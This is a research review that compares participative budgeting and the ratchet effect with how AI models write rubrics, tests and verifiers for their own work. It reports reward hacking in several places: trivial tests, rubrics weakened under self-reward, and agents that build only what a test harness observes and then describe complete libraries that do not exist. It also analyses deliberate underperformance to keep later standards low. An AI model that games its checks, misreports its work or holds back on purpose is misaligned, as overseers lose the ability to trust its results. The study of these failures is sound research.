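Some evidence supports the second of these. *The Role of Information or The Information from Roles?* combined 60 studies of planning and performance and found that taking part in budgeting can improve managers' work by making their role clearer. Managers who understood their role better seemed to look for more of the information they needed to do it well. This resembles the argument that writing a rubric helps a model plan its answer, and it has the same limit, because a manager can gain this clarity by discussing a target that somebody else finally decides.

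Studies outside the laboratory do find that participation is associated with better performance. The meta-analysis *Reconsidering the participative budgeting–performance relation* (Derfuss, 2016) found a positive and significant relation overall. The relation held across settings for the performance of managers and departments, and for performance against the budget. For whole organisations, results varied too much between settings to support a general claim.

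For individual managers, the strength of the relation differed between objective and subjective measures of performance, and between managers who rated themselves in absolute terms and those who compared themselves with others. It also differed between private companies and the public sector.

Some of this relation could exist even if participation did nothing for the work. Managers who negotiate an easy budget can meet it more easily. Those who had a say may also rate their own results more kindly, and companies may give their best managers more say. Results for whole organisations are weaker and less consistent, as one would expect if part of the apparent benefit came from how performance was measured, though many other things affect how an organisation performs.

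In one study of real sales targets, the good and bad effects of participation were hard to tell apart. Anderson, Dekker and Sedatole (2010), in *An Empirical Examination of Goals and Performance-to-Goal*, followed 61 stores of an American retailer over ten quarters. The company introduced a bonus for performance against a goal and let store managers help set the goal. Goals fell after the change, but they also predicted the stores' later sales better.

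Participation could have made the goals more accurate in two ways. The managers may have used what they knew about their stores to correct unrealistic goals. Or they may have asked for goals they were sure to reach, and then had little reason to sell more once they had reached them, especially if a good quarter might bring a higher goal next time. An accurate goal helps a company order stock, but accuracy alone doesn't show that the goal is as high as it should be. Judging that requires knowing what the store could have sold, and the company was relying on the manager for that information.

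Slack can be useful. Stevens notes that it can absorb shocks when conditions are uncertain, and that superiors sometimes allow it to encourage cooperation and new ideas. A store manager with no slack may stop trying anything that could fail. But these benefits are a reason for superiors to grant some slack openly, as the managers who traded slack for effort did, not for employees to take it by understating what is possible.

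On this evidence, letting employees help set their targets is worth the risk of easy targets mainly when they know something that should change the target. If they lack only motivation, a well-explained target from someone else will work nearly as well. People are least likely to set easy targets when they have to tell someone what they expect to achieve, and most likely when they set targets alone, anonymously and repeatedly. Giving a reviewer the power to reject proposals reduces the risk further, but only if the reviewer knows enough to recognise an honest proposal, or can ask for a better one without cancelling the work.

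## Whether AI systems write criteria that are too easy or incomplete

A model may leave features out of a rubric because training has rewarded easy rubrics, or because it failed to identify those features. The resulting score looks the same either way, but a better-designed reward would help only in the first case.

Reinforcement learning can move a model towards writing easy rubrics even if the model never reasons about its own advantage. Easy criteria are strategic in a broad sense whenever the model writes them because training rewarded it for doing so.

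Several kinds of evidence could show whether a model omits criteria to make its score easier to earn or because it overlooks them. Suppose a model can build only seven of ten features. If it is making the score easier, its rubric should omit the three features it cannot build, but include them when another model will do the work or when the score no longer affects its reward. If it is overlooking things, the gaps should appear whoever does the work, include features it could have built, and shrink when it has more time to think. Oversights should also produce some criteria that are too strict, which a model seeking an easy score would have no reason to write.

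### A model rewarded for meeting its own rubric

Yu and colleagues came closest to a direct test by training their model, which writes a rubric before each answer, with different rewards. They taught Qwen3-8B-Base this format with about 5,000 examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then trained it on 27,000 requests from OpenRubrics, a dataset with a reference rubric for each request. The reference rubrics are synthetic, so the experiment compares a model's own criteria with criteria from other models, not human experts.

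The grading model counted hard rules twice as much as general principles. The reward came from the reference rubric in one version, from the model's own rubric in another, and from both in a third.

| | Untrained model | Outside rubric | Own rubric | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on three instruction-following benchmarks | 46.23 | 56.81 | 57.17 | 57.88 |
| EvalAgent, a benchmark of open-ended tasks | 28.84 | 47.77 | 43.02 | 50.12 |
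| Accuracy of a judge that uses the model's rubrics | 71.26 | 74.55 | 68.13 | 73.63 |
| Share of EvalAgent's reference criteria that the model's rubrics cover | 31.5 | 44.2 | 40.5 | 43.6 |

On instruction-following, the model scored 0.36 points higher with its own rubric than with the outside one. This is best treated as a tie, because the lead came entirely from one of the three benchmarks and Yu and colleagues did not repeat their training runs. A smaller model had a larger lead when trained on its own rubrics, scoring 43.21 to 39.55 on two of the benchmarks. On open-ended tasks, where a good rubric is harder to write, the model trained on its own rubrics scored lower on EvalAgent and on one of two other benchmarks.

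The third row of the table is the best evidence that the reward damaged the criteria. Yu and colleagues gave each version's rubrics to a separate judge and tested how well it recognised the better answers in a standard test set. The judge did worse with rubrics from the model trained on its own criteria than with rubrics from the untrained model. The trained model's reward had never penalised a poor criterion that the answer met.

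When Ding and colleagues trained a rubric writer without expert rubrics, they used a different reward, which favoured criteria that separated good answers from bad ones. The rubric writer judged answers more accurately overall after training than before. The two studies differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that the reward caused the harm, rather than the model writing its own criteria.

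The model's answers scored 69.0% on one benchmark and 75.5% on another when graded against its own rubrics. If it had learned to write easy criteria, these scores should have been close to 100%. A version rewarded only on outside rubrics scored 68.7% and 75.1% on the rubrics it wrote, so rewarding a model for meeting its own criteria barely raised the rate at which it met them. Splitting a few easy features into ten criteria would have earned a high reward under Yu and colleagues' formula, but the model does not seem to have learned to do this in about 90 training steps.

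The model trained on its own rubrics wrote about as many criteria per request as the model trained on outside rubrics (8.5 compared with 8.8), but its criteria covered 3.7 percentage points less of the reference rubrics. This may be because its training rewarded easy criteria. But such a reward can't explain why even the model trained on outside rubrics missed more than half of the reference criteria.

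### A reward for writing enough criteria

Yu and colleagues also tested the version trained on both rubrics without the part of the reward that favoured rubrics of about ten criteria. On EvalAgent, the average rubric shrank from 8.3 criteria to 4.5, and performance fell by 4.5 points. Rubrics also became shorter on two instruction-following benchmarks, but performance hardly changed. Short rubrics therefore did more harm on EvalAgent's open-ended tasks, where requests leave more requirements unstated.

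This looks like the lowballing that the term was meant to prevent, but the model may write short rubrics by default when nothing rewards longer ones. The untrained model wrote only 4.2 criteria on the same benchmark. The short rubrics also merged several requirements into one criterion, which does not always make a rubric easier to satisfy.

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of meeting each of two unrelated requirements. If each requirement is a separate criterion, the answer earns 0.7 of the available points on average. If the model merges them into one criterion and the grader insists on both, the expected score falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the grader accepts an answer that meets either one, it rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. Merging therefore raises the expected score only when the grader is lenient. Mahmoud and colleagues found that graders often make this mistake, but Yu and colleagues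 do not report how often theirs did.

Both sides of the argument about who should write the criteria can cite this study. Supporters of self-written criteria can say that a model matched the results of outside rubrics without using any in its reward. They can add that writing a rubric first helped even when only the outside rubric counted, with an average of 56.81 compared with 54.01 for a model that reasoned freely before answering. Opponents can reply that the model's rubrics became worse tests, that a fixed outside model still did the grading, and that the rubrics stayed detailed only because of an extra reward.

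Both readings are fair because they concern different uses of a rubric. The self-written rubrics worked well as plans for the model's own answers but poorly as standards for judging other answers. Yu and colleagues describe them as cues that help the model control its own writing.

### Easy tests as a way to earn reward

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code-A1* that a single model that writes both programs and their tests will write trivial tests if it can see the program, because the reward for passing the tests makes up for the penalty for writing weak ones.

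Their own reward formula shows why. Let p be the share of new tests that a program passes. The program's author earns p. The tests' author earns half a point if all the tests are valid, plus half of 1 − p for exposing faults. If one model collected both rewards for valid tests, it would receive

p + 0.5 + 0.5(1 − p) = 1 + 0.5p

which is highest when the program passes everything. The easiest valid tests therefore pay best, even though the formula rewards the tests' author for finding faults. Wang and colleagues avoid this by training two separate models with opposed rewards, and by checking every test against a known correct program. Their system matched or beat training on human-written tests. But the single-model version they compared it with could not see the code when it wrote tests, so the experiments did not measure how often a model takes the easy option.

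In the experiment by Sheng and colleagues, rubrics became easier to satisfy once the researchers stopped rewarding informative criteria. Rising scores on self-written criteria are not enough to show that the criteria have become easier, because an improving model will meet more of them even if their difficulty never changes. To distinguish easier criteria from better answers, researchers would have to apply early and late rubrics to the same fixed set of answers.

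### What test authors miss when easy tests earn nothing

Experiments show that AI systems can write incomplete criteria by accident, even when they aren't rewarded for making the criteria easy. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents detailed written specifications of 165 open-source programs, asked for a complete set of tests for each, and measured the results by mutation testing.

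In mutation testing, researchers make copies of a correct program and plant one fault in each. They then run the tests on every faulty copy, called a mutant. Suppose a shop's program gives free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and a mutant gives it only on orders above £50. Both versions pass a test with an order of £80, so that test misses the fault. A test with an order of exactly £50 catches it. The measure is

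mutation score = mutants that fail at least one valid test / all mutants

TestSuiteBench has an average of 74 mutants per program, which are faulty versions that each break a single requirement in the specification. A test is valid only if the correct program passes it. Without this condition, a test that every program fails would earn a perfect score. The agents that wrote the tests also wrote programs from the same specifications, and the researchers ran the benchmark's reference tests on those programs.

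| Model | Planted faults its tests caught | Valid tests | Reference tests its own program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

These agents could build most of what the specification described, but their tests missed many ways a program could violate it. In one case, the specification said a search command accepts several files, and a mutant ignored all but the first. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file, so its tests missed the fault.

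When the researchers also let GPT-5.6 Sol run the correct program, more of its tests were valid, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so an unclear specification does not explain the low scores. More reasoning made a larger difference. The same model caught 31.3% of the faults at its lowest reasoning setting and 46.5% at a very high one, as one would expect if the model was overlooking things.

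Different models also missed many of the same faults. Tests written by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were run on the same planted faults, and 41% were missed by all three, compared with about 18% if their misses had been independent. Adding tests written by another company's model therefore catches fewer of the missed faults than that model's own score would suggest.

This is a demanding standard, because a typical program in the benchmark has 679 reference tests, and most mutants fail only one of them. Ordinary faults may be easier to find. The agents had nothing to gain from weak tests, since nobody used those tests to judge their programs. We can therefore learn a lot from the results about what agents overlook, but not about what the same agents would do if easy tests raised their own scores.

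Agents may not need many tests to do well. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes requests for tests of specific gaps, found that better models wrote fewer but more precise tests. Human tests are also not always much stronger than agents' tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared tests written by agents and people in open-source projects. It classed an assertion, a statement that checks a condition, as weak if it checked only something like whether a value existed or had the right type. Weak assertions made up 14.63% of the agents' assertions, a somewhat higher share than for people, but the researchers had expected a clearer gap.

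Some tests agents write are not really criteria. In the runs that Chen and colleagues analysed, agents' test files contained more statements that printed a value than assertions, so the agents seem to have used the tests largely to see what a program was doing. When the researchers told four models to write more or fewer test files, the number of problems solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, which was not statistically significant.

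### Tests that share their author's assumptions

AI systems can also write criteria that are too strict. In *VerifierBench* (2026), Yin, Chen and colleagues asked 19 models to write verifiers, programs that must accept every valid solution to a task and reject every invalid one. They ran these verifiers on 4,993 hidden solutions to 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted between 21% and 70% of the valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid ones.

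In the records that Yin and colleagues examined in detail, most of the wrongly rejected solutions had been checked by verifiers that rejected everything. Models trying to make a test easy would have made the opposite error and accepted wrong solutions. Factual errors, such as the criteria that contradicted medical facts in the audit by Guan and colleagues, are also a sign that a model wrote the criteria badly, not that it made them easy on purpose.

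The models had tested their verifiers before submitting them, but the tests did not expose the faults. In 8 of the 16 verifiers that Yin and colleagues reviewed, the model had tried only solutions that its mistaken rule already allowed, which the researchers call confirmatory self-testing. Another verifier mishandled solutions that left out an optional setting, and the model had included that setting in every valid solution it tried. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the faults.

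In the other 8 reviewed verifiers, the author never got a complete valid solution to pass. One verifier for a banking task checked the tools used against a list of permitted tools, but the list omitted a harmless lookup that the task allowed, so the verifier rejected all nine valid solutions. Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain known failures, so the cases do not show how common each mistake is.

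The strictness that Yin and colleagues found is good evidence against models deliberately writing easy criteria. But it is weak reassurance when a model judges its own work, because that work may follow the same mistaken rule as the criteria.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) studied agents that checked their own work. The 17 tasks came from finite element analysis, a method for calculating how structures deform by dividing them into small pieces. Six models worked in two agent systems that let them run, test and revise code. In 249 of the 1,020 runs, the agent submitted a program that failed an independent check. Language models sorted these failures by what was wrong with the agent's own checks, and one run could have several faults.

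| Fault in the agent's own checks | Share of the 249 failed runs |
|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant cases | 73.1% |
| Agent relied on general checks that could not confirm the numbers | 70.3% |
| Program and check shared an untested assumption or error | 28.5% |
| Agent adjusted the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the output | 12.0% |
| Agent changed the program after testing and did not retest it | 6.0% |
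| Tests were too lenient to catch meaningful errors | 4.4% |

The shared assumptions are a measured example of the blind spots that supporters of separation worry about. In one run, Kimi K3 misread what a material parameter meant and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results. The program passed the model's own tests but failed four of the five independent checks.

Lenient tests were the rarest fault and the one that most resembles lowballing. In one, GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement the test was supposed to measure, so a program that predicted no movement would have passed. Even this could be a simple mistake about scale.

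These percentages describe only failed runs. The 71 runs with a shared assumption make up about 7% of all runs, and Hamdi and colleagues did not examine how often correct programs had equally poor tests. The sorting also involved much judgement, since the three models doing it fully agreed on only 104 of the 249 cases.

In a separate part of the study, models that were better at writing programs were not consistently better at testing them. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program in 87.1% of attempts, more than any other model, but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra scored about 82% on both measures.

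The researchers then had GPT-6 Astra write programs while Claude Fable 5.1 tested them without seeing the source code. The pair had an estimated 88.8% chance of succeeding three times in a row on a task, compared with at most 78.8% for any single agent. But neither model was tested as a single agent, so part of the improvement could come from using stronger models.

### Agents that stop too early

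An AI system also sets a criterion when it decides that its work is finished. In *Building to the Test* (2026), Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz of Microsoft asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild an interactive data table for a different web framework, as a library that other programmers could reuse. They gave the agents the original program as the specification and measured the results with 222 tests of how the table behaves.

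In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They built genuine libraries and stopped on their own, but the libraries passed only 148 to 189 of the 222 tests. The agents had checked their work with unit tests, which test pieces of code in isolation and could not show how the table responded to a user. One agent considered testing the table in a browser but decided that "the unit tests cover the logic".

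In twelve other runs, the agents could run the 222 tests and see the names of those that failed. Eleven did so, and all eleven passed at least 221. With this feedback, the agents could produce nearly all of the missing behaviour, so their own standard for finished work had been below that level. That fits the definition of lowballing and resembles the under-scoping in Anthropic's coding system. But nothing in the experiment rewarded the agents for stopping early. The agents could also see from the names of the failed tests what they had missed, so accidental omission explains the result at least as well.

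The agents that used the tests failed in another way. In seven of the eleven runs, a demonstration page implemented some of the tested behaviour itself, and the library that the user had asked for either lacked that behaviour or had a version that nothing used. Disabling the unused library code did not change the scores. One agent's notes included a plan to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

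Ma and colleagues say such notes point to a failure of integrity, though the agents' final messages, which described complete libraries that did not exist, could also mean that the agents failed to notice the problem. The agents' behaviour is some of the most calculated in any of these studies, but they were fitting their work to somebody else's test, not writing an easy one. The experiment had only 18 runs and one task, so it doesn't show how common either failure is.

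### Rubrics that reward dishonest answers

Rubrics for written answers have similar gaps. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the example of a model-written rubric that checked only whether an answer named the right capital, so an answer with another factual error received full marks.

Qin and colleagues measured such gaps in ImpossibleRubrics, the benchmark that includes the ivermectin question. In each task, the evidence cannot support the answer that the user demands, so an honest answer has to say so. Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of these tasks. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote the answer it expected to score highest. A smaller Claude model graded this answer and an honest one, and Claude Opus 5 checked whether the first answer made claims that the evidence did not support. A rubric failed if an answer with such claims scored at least as high as the honest one.

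The failure rates ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for the small GPT-5.4-mini. Three versions of GPT-5.6 had the next lowest rates, at 10% to 11%. Qin and colleagues consider the broad gap between stronger and weaker models meaningful, but not the small differences within each group. Claude Opus 5 might have had an advantage because it also wrote and checked the dishonest answers. But on a harder set of 45 tasks, its failure rate was similar whether it or GPT-5.5 wrote those answers (36% and 33%).

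As with the ivermectin rubric, the models that wrote the rubrics gained nothing from the gaps. The gaps also look accidental, because they appeared inconsistently. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 harder tasks, and on 27 of those tasks, some of the six had an exploitable gap and others did not. A reminder to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate for all three models that received it, though only one of the decreases was clearly larger than chance would explain. Failures still occurred on 22% to 49% of the harder tasks. Good rubrics were possible, since those based on the benchmark's own list of permitted and forbidden claims never failed on these tasks.

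Qin and colleagues warn that the failure rates depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer is dishonest. They tested three models in this role, using the same 45 rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 and the same answers and scores. The failure rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two models flagged every answer that Claude Opus 5 flagged, and many more. The headline range of 8% to 26% relies on Claude Opus 5's decisions, so it could be much too low, but the researchers could not establish which model was most accurate.

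### How much is strategic

There is very little evidence that models write weak criteria strategically. The best evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who found that rubric quality declined when they rewarded a model for meeting its own criteria. Even then, the model did not learn to give itself nearly full marks. The largest gaps appeared in experiments where writing weak criteria did not benefit the model.

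These findings do not show that capable models would resist a reward for easy criteria. Yu and colleagues trained a small model for a short time, and the studies of leading models mostly did not include such a reward. A more decisive experiment would train a leading model for a long time, have it write criteria for its own work and for another model's, and compare what it leaves out of each.

If a rubric has an accidental gap and training rewards a model for answers that exploit it, the model has an incentive to leave the gap open when it writes the next rubric.

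## Whether raising the standard after good results makes agents hold back

Doing well can make it harder for later work to pass. In an American tyre factory that the sociologist Stanley Mathewson described in 1931, workers on piece rates pushed their earnings up to $12 a day, and the employer immediately cut the rate. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes one worker, who explained that everyone now knew the job would never pay more than $7 a day. The workers could have produced much more but deliberately held back.

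Agents may hold back if good results raise the standard they must meet later. This is called the ratchet effect, and it reportedly caused the Soviet bonus rule to fail. It reduces the work itself, whereas people who lowball can set an easy target and then beat it. The ratchet effect can arise even when someone else writes the criteria, if that person bases them on past results.

### How much of the reward survives

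In *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) modelled an enterprise that plans over many periods and knows that its results will influence its targets. In a simple version, the enterprise earns a bonus of b for each unit above its target and loses b for each unit below it. The next target is the current one plus a share λ of any excess. The enterprise discounts future payments at a rate r, so a payment in the next period is worth 1/(1 + r) times the same payment now.

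Suppose the enterprise makes one extra unit today and leaves its later output unchanged. It gains b at once. The next target is then higher by λ, which costs the enterprise bλ. That higher target also shrinks the next excess, so only a share 1 − λ of the increase carries over to the period after that, and so on. In today's terms, the total loss is

bλ/(1 + r) + bλ(1 − λ)/(1 + r)² + bλ(1 − λ)²/(1 + r)³ + … = bλ/(r + λ)

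and the real reward for the extra unit is

b − bλ/(r + λ) = b × r/(r + λ)

With r = 0.1 and λ = 0.4, this is 0.2b, so the incentive falls by four-fifths. If the official bonus is $10 per unit, the enterprise gains from making an extra unit only if the effort costs it less than $2.

| Discount rate | Incentive left if λ = 0.1 | If λ = 0.4 | If λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | 50% | 20% | 9% |
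| r = 1 | 91% | 71% | 50% |
| r = 10 | 99% | 96% | 91% |

A perfectly patient enterprise, with r = 0, has no incentive to beat its target, however small λ is. If it beats its target by 10 units once and λ is 0.4, its later targets are higher by 4, 2.4, 1.44 and so on, which adds up to 10. It eventually gives back the whole bonus and gains only by having the money sooner. A smaller λ spreads the repayment over a longer time without reducing it. Charness and colleagues note that the size of the effect in Weitzman's model depends on how much the future matters, not on how many periods there are.

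The target in this model follows a mechanical rule. In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, by Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, the planner instead learns from results what the firm can produce and revises the scheme accordingly. A capable firm can then gain by appearing less capable than it is. A binding promise to ignore the results would solve the problem, but planners and employers can rarely make one.

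### Passing for a less able worker

Charness and colleagues tested this with 159 students in France. Some played firms that rented out a food stand on campus, and others played skilled workers who ran it. A computer played the unskilled workers, who made up two-thirds of the workforce. The rent was low in the first week. The firm then saw whether its worker had produced a lot or a little, but not whether the worker was skilled. Based on this, it chose a low or a high rent for the next two weeks.

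A skilled worker who produced a lot in the first week earned 35 points, then 34 more if the firm charged the high rent, for a total of 69. One who produced little earned 22.5 points at first, but 70 more if the firm kept the rent low, for a total of 92.5.

Skilled workers chose high output 93% of the time in practice rounds that ended after the first week, but only 38% of the time when they knew that a second stage would follow. Their caution was justified because firms charged the high rent after 92% of high outputs and 12% of low ones. Four of the 14 skilled workers still chose high output every time.

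Competition nearly eliminated the effect. When two firms competed for each worker, skilled workers chose high output every time. Firms then charged successful workers the high rent in only 30% of cases, and nearly all the workers charged that rent moved to the other firm. When two workers competed for each job, skilled workers chose high output 88% of the time, even though firms raised the rent after good results as often as before. Low output was no longer worthwhile, because firms that saw it offered the job to the other worker first in 37% of cases. So the standard can keep rising without making people hold back, if holding back puts their work at risk.

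To hold back, people also need to understand that their results affect the later standard. Charness and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment by Chaudhuri in which most participants revealed their ability anyway, perhaps because the game was complicated. In a 1999 experiment by Cooper and colleagues, students and Chinese managers learned to hold back, but it took them some time.

### Working slowly on purpose

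The students in France chose their output from two options on a screen, whereas Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, had people fill envelopes for a university's alumni association in Texas. They worked for two ten-minute periods and earned 20 cents per envelope in the first. In some groups, the rate fell to 10 cents in the second period if people had filled more than 29 envelopes in the first. About three-quarters of people could exceed that number when they had no reason to hold back.

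| What led to a pay cut | Average output in the first period | Share of people who filled 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6 | 24% |
| The person's own output exceeded 29 | 29.4 | 71% |
| At least four people in a group of seven exceeded 29 | 33.5 | 29% |
| The same group rule, after three minutes of discussion | 31.7 | 53% |

Pay explains the result for individuals. People who faced no threat of a pay cut got faster, filling an average of 34.6 envelopes in the first period and 44.7 in the second. Someone working at that pace under the individual rule would earn a total of $11.39. Stopping at 29 envelopes in the first period would raise that total to $14.74, if the lost practice did not slow the person down later. But Cardella and Depew found that holding back did reduce later productivity, probably because people had practised less. A ratchet can therefore reduce workers' skill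 as well as their effort.

Under the group rule, each person did best by working at full speed while others held back, and output hardly fell. A short conversation restored much of the restraint, even though people worked in private and could not check whether others kept to an agreement. Judging a group instead of individuals is therefore a weak safeguard if its members can coordinate.

The researchers in the previous study announced the exact threshold, which employers seldom do. Bellemare and Shearer (2014), in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, studied tree planters who did not know they were in an experiment. The firm normally inspected each piece of land and set a rate per tree before planting began. On two pieces of land, the manager told the planters there had been no time to inspect. The rate would start at 16 cents per tree, and the firm would raise it, including for trees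 already planted, if their average output over the first few days was lower than on a similar piece of land. The manager had chosen land with the same conditions as the comparison land, so the planters could get a higher rate only by planting fewer trees than they were able to.

Overall, output fell by 19%. On a job that was due to last five days, planters planted about 265 (15%) fewer trees a day. On a ten-day job, where they would benefit from a higher rate for longer, they planted 571 fewer a day. Bellemare and Shearer put this drop at 30% in their introduction and 39.6% in their results. The difference between the jobs fits Weitzman's point about the weight of the future, but the crew on the longer job was also smaller (8 planters compared with 15), which may have made coordination easier. On the shorter job, output fell mainly on the second day, after the planters had time to talk.

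### Do higher targets put managers off?

Companies tend to raise targets after good years, but this need not discourage anyone. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) argue in *The Ratchet Effect* that the tests in earlier studies could detect a ratchet effect where none existed. Suppose a manager with a target of 100 achieves 120, expects to achieve 115 next year, and receives a new target of 108. The new target is higher but may be easier to beat than the first, and the good year has not harmed the manager.

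Matejka and colleagues used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 to test whether managers found their targets harder after doing well. Managers found them easier, so the researchers reject the ratchet effect for this group. The pattern was stronger where successful managers knew more than their superiors about future results and where long-term commitments were more credible. The measure relies on managers' own impressions, and a good year may make any target look easier. Still, the finding is a good reason not to treat every rise in a standard as a penalty, because what matters is whether the standard rises by more than the person's prospects improve.

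Ratchets can also help when people set their own targets. In the 1991 study by Chow and colleagues, the lower limit on budgets that reduced slack was based on past performance. Slack is a risky measure of success, though, because someone who could produce 15 units but deliberately produces 10 to keep the limit low, and then sets a target of 10, has no slack. A company that uses past results to stop people from setting low targets therefore needs some evidence of what they could have achieved.

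### Rubrics that follow the model's ability

Some training methods for AI systems now adjust their standards in a similar way. EvoRubric drops criteria that every answer meets. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* describes CoCA, which also makes criteria easier when the model cannot meet them. For each request, training goes through the following steps.

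1. The model writes four answers from the request alone, and four more with the rubric in its instructions.
2. A fixed outside model, DeepSeek-V3.2, marks all eight answers on every criterion.
3. If all eight answers meet a criterion, DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrites it to be stricter. If all eight fail, it rewrites the criterion to accept partial progress. Other criteria stay the same, including any that the model meets only when it can see the rubric.
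4. The outside model marks the answers again on the rewritten criteria, and the new scores become the rewards.
5. If one of the answers written with the rubric meets every criterion that the model could meet only with that help, and also outscores the best unaided answer, the system uses it to improve the model's unaided answers. Otherwise, the system trains the model to write better answers with the rubric in view.

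One medical request asked how often to screen for side effects. The rubric required answers to ask where the clinician worked, but none of the eight did, so the new criterion accepted answers that acknowledged that practice differs between regions. All eight answers met a criterion about screening, so its new version also required them to explicitly recommend repeating the screening.

These rewrites gave the training algorithm more to learn from by creating score differences within 42% to 45% of the groups in which all the unaided answers had scored the same. With Qwen3-8B, the full method scored 46.86 on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 43.11 without the rewriting and 41.88 for standard training with fixed rubrics. Another model audited samples of the rewrites and judged that 94% to 98% kept the original intention.

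But under these rules, weak answers can lead to an easier criterion, just as slow planting led to a higher rate per tree. If a model can ask about the clinician's location but leaves the question out of all eight answers, it no longer has to ask it to get the point.

### Why an easier rubric is not a reward

The planters wanted more money, and a looser criterion does raise a model's score. But a point that every answer in the group earns has no effect on training, so the model gains nothing when CoCA loosens a criterion so much that all four unaided answers meet it.

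Now suppose the criterion is worth half the points on the rubric, all four answers earn the other half, and one of them also meets the original criterion. CoCA leaves the criterion unchanged, so that answer scores 1.0 and the other three score 0.5. The successful answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training makes answers like the successful one more likely.

CoCA also discards its rewritten criteria after using them. When the same request comes up again, the original rubric applies, so a poor result has no effect on later criteria. In terms of Weitzman's model, λ is zero between rounds.

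The adjustment lasts longer in *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), which describes a method that trains one copy of a model to answer requests and another to write rubrics. In each round, the rubric writer first learns from the current model's answers, and the answering model then trains on the resulting rubrics. The writer's reward for each criterion is p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that meet it. This is 0.25 when half of them do, 0.11 when seven out of eight do, and zero when all or none do. As the answers improve, the writer therefore has to find harder criteria to keep its reward high, and it keeps what it has learned for the next round.

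Part of the rubric writer's reward depends on ranking a fixed set of answers correctly, which limits how far weak answers could lower the standard. In the second round, an updated rubric writer improved the answering model more than the previous one did on all four benchmarks. The Chinese company Tencent already uses a model trained with this method, in which standards rise with the model's ability, to answer tens of millions of search requests a day in WeChat.

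Even here, training gives the answering model no incentive to hold back. The algorithm credits each answer only with its own score, not with its effect on the next round's rubrics. This is equivalent to an infinite discount rate r. As r grows, r/(r + λ) approaches 1, so the full incentive to do well remains even if the standard rises by the whole amount of every improvement.

### When later standards could matter

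That argument no longer holds if a developer rewards an agent for its total results over many rounds. Suppose an agent has to complete a weekly quota of software repairs for a company, which raises the quota by 40% of any excess. If training values each week's reward at γ = 0.9 times that of the week before, then r = 1/γ − 1, or about 0.11, and the agent keeps only 22% of the incentive to beat its quota. This could affect the agent's behaviour even if it didn't understand ratchets, because training would favour the pattern of work that earned the most in the long run. If the agent also proposed its own quota, it would have a reason both to propose a low one and to avoid beating it by much.

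Memory could make holding back easier, though it would not create this incentive on its own. An agent with notes from earlier weeks could work out that good results had led to higher quotas, as the workers in the tyre factory did. If it also had a goal beyond the current task, such as keeping its future workload small, it could hold back even though its training did not reward this.

Ordinary training would tend to correct a model that holds back, as long as some of its answers showed its full ability, because those answers would score higher. If the model held back equally in every answer, the algorithm would have nothing better to reward. CoCA could then treat the model as unable rather than unwilling to meet the criterion and loosen it, but only if the model failed even when shown the rubric.

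Neither the CoCA nor the DynamicRubric experiments were designed to test whether models underperform to keep later standards low. The models in both improved with training, so if they held back, it did not prevent progress. The results cannot rule out a smaller effect, because nobody knows how well the models could have done. The envelope experiment suggests a more direct test. Researchers could give an agent the same tasks under a fixed standard and under one where a high first-round score makes the second round harder, then compare the first-round scores. Repeating this with and without memory, and with rewards for one round or both, would show whether holding back depends on memory or on how many rounds are rewarded.

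## Whether criteria change once the outputs are known

Criteria can change after work has begun because people sometimes discover what they want only by looking at examples. People may also loosen or swap criteria so that a disappointing result passes. Some training methods revise criteria by design. For example, CoCA can make a criterion easier if no answer meets it. Any of these changes can raise the score even if the work stays the same.

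### Learning what was wanted

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues introduced the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They gave a tool for writing criteria to nine people who built products with language models, and watched them use it in sessions of up to 40 minutes. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already listed up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. The participants chose criteria for these lists, with suggestions from another model, and graded some of the lists as good or bad.

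Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Grading also exposed gaps in rules they had already written. All of them had a rule against hashtags, but one participant noticed that some lists turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to decide whether that was acceptable. Five participants also reinterpreted criteria to fit what the model usually produced. Two had required every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the lists varied, they wanted to require only that most were.

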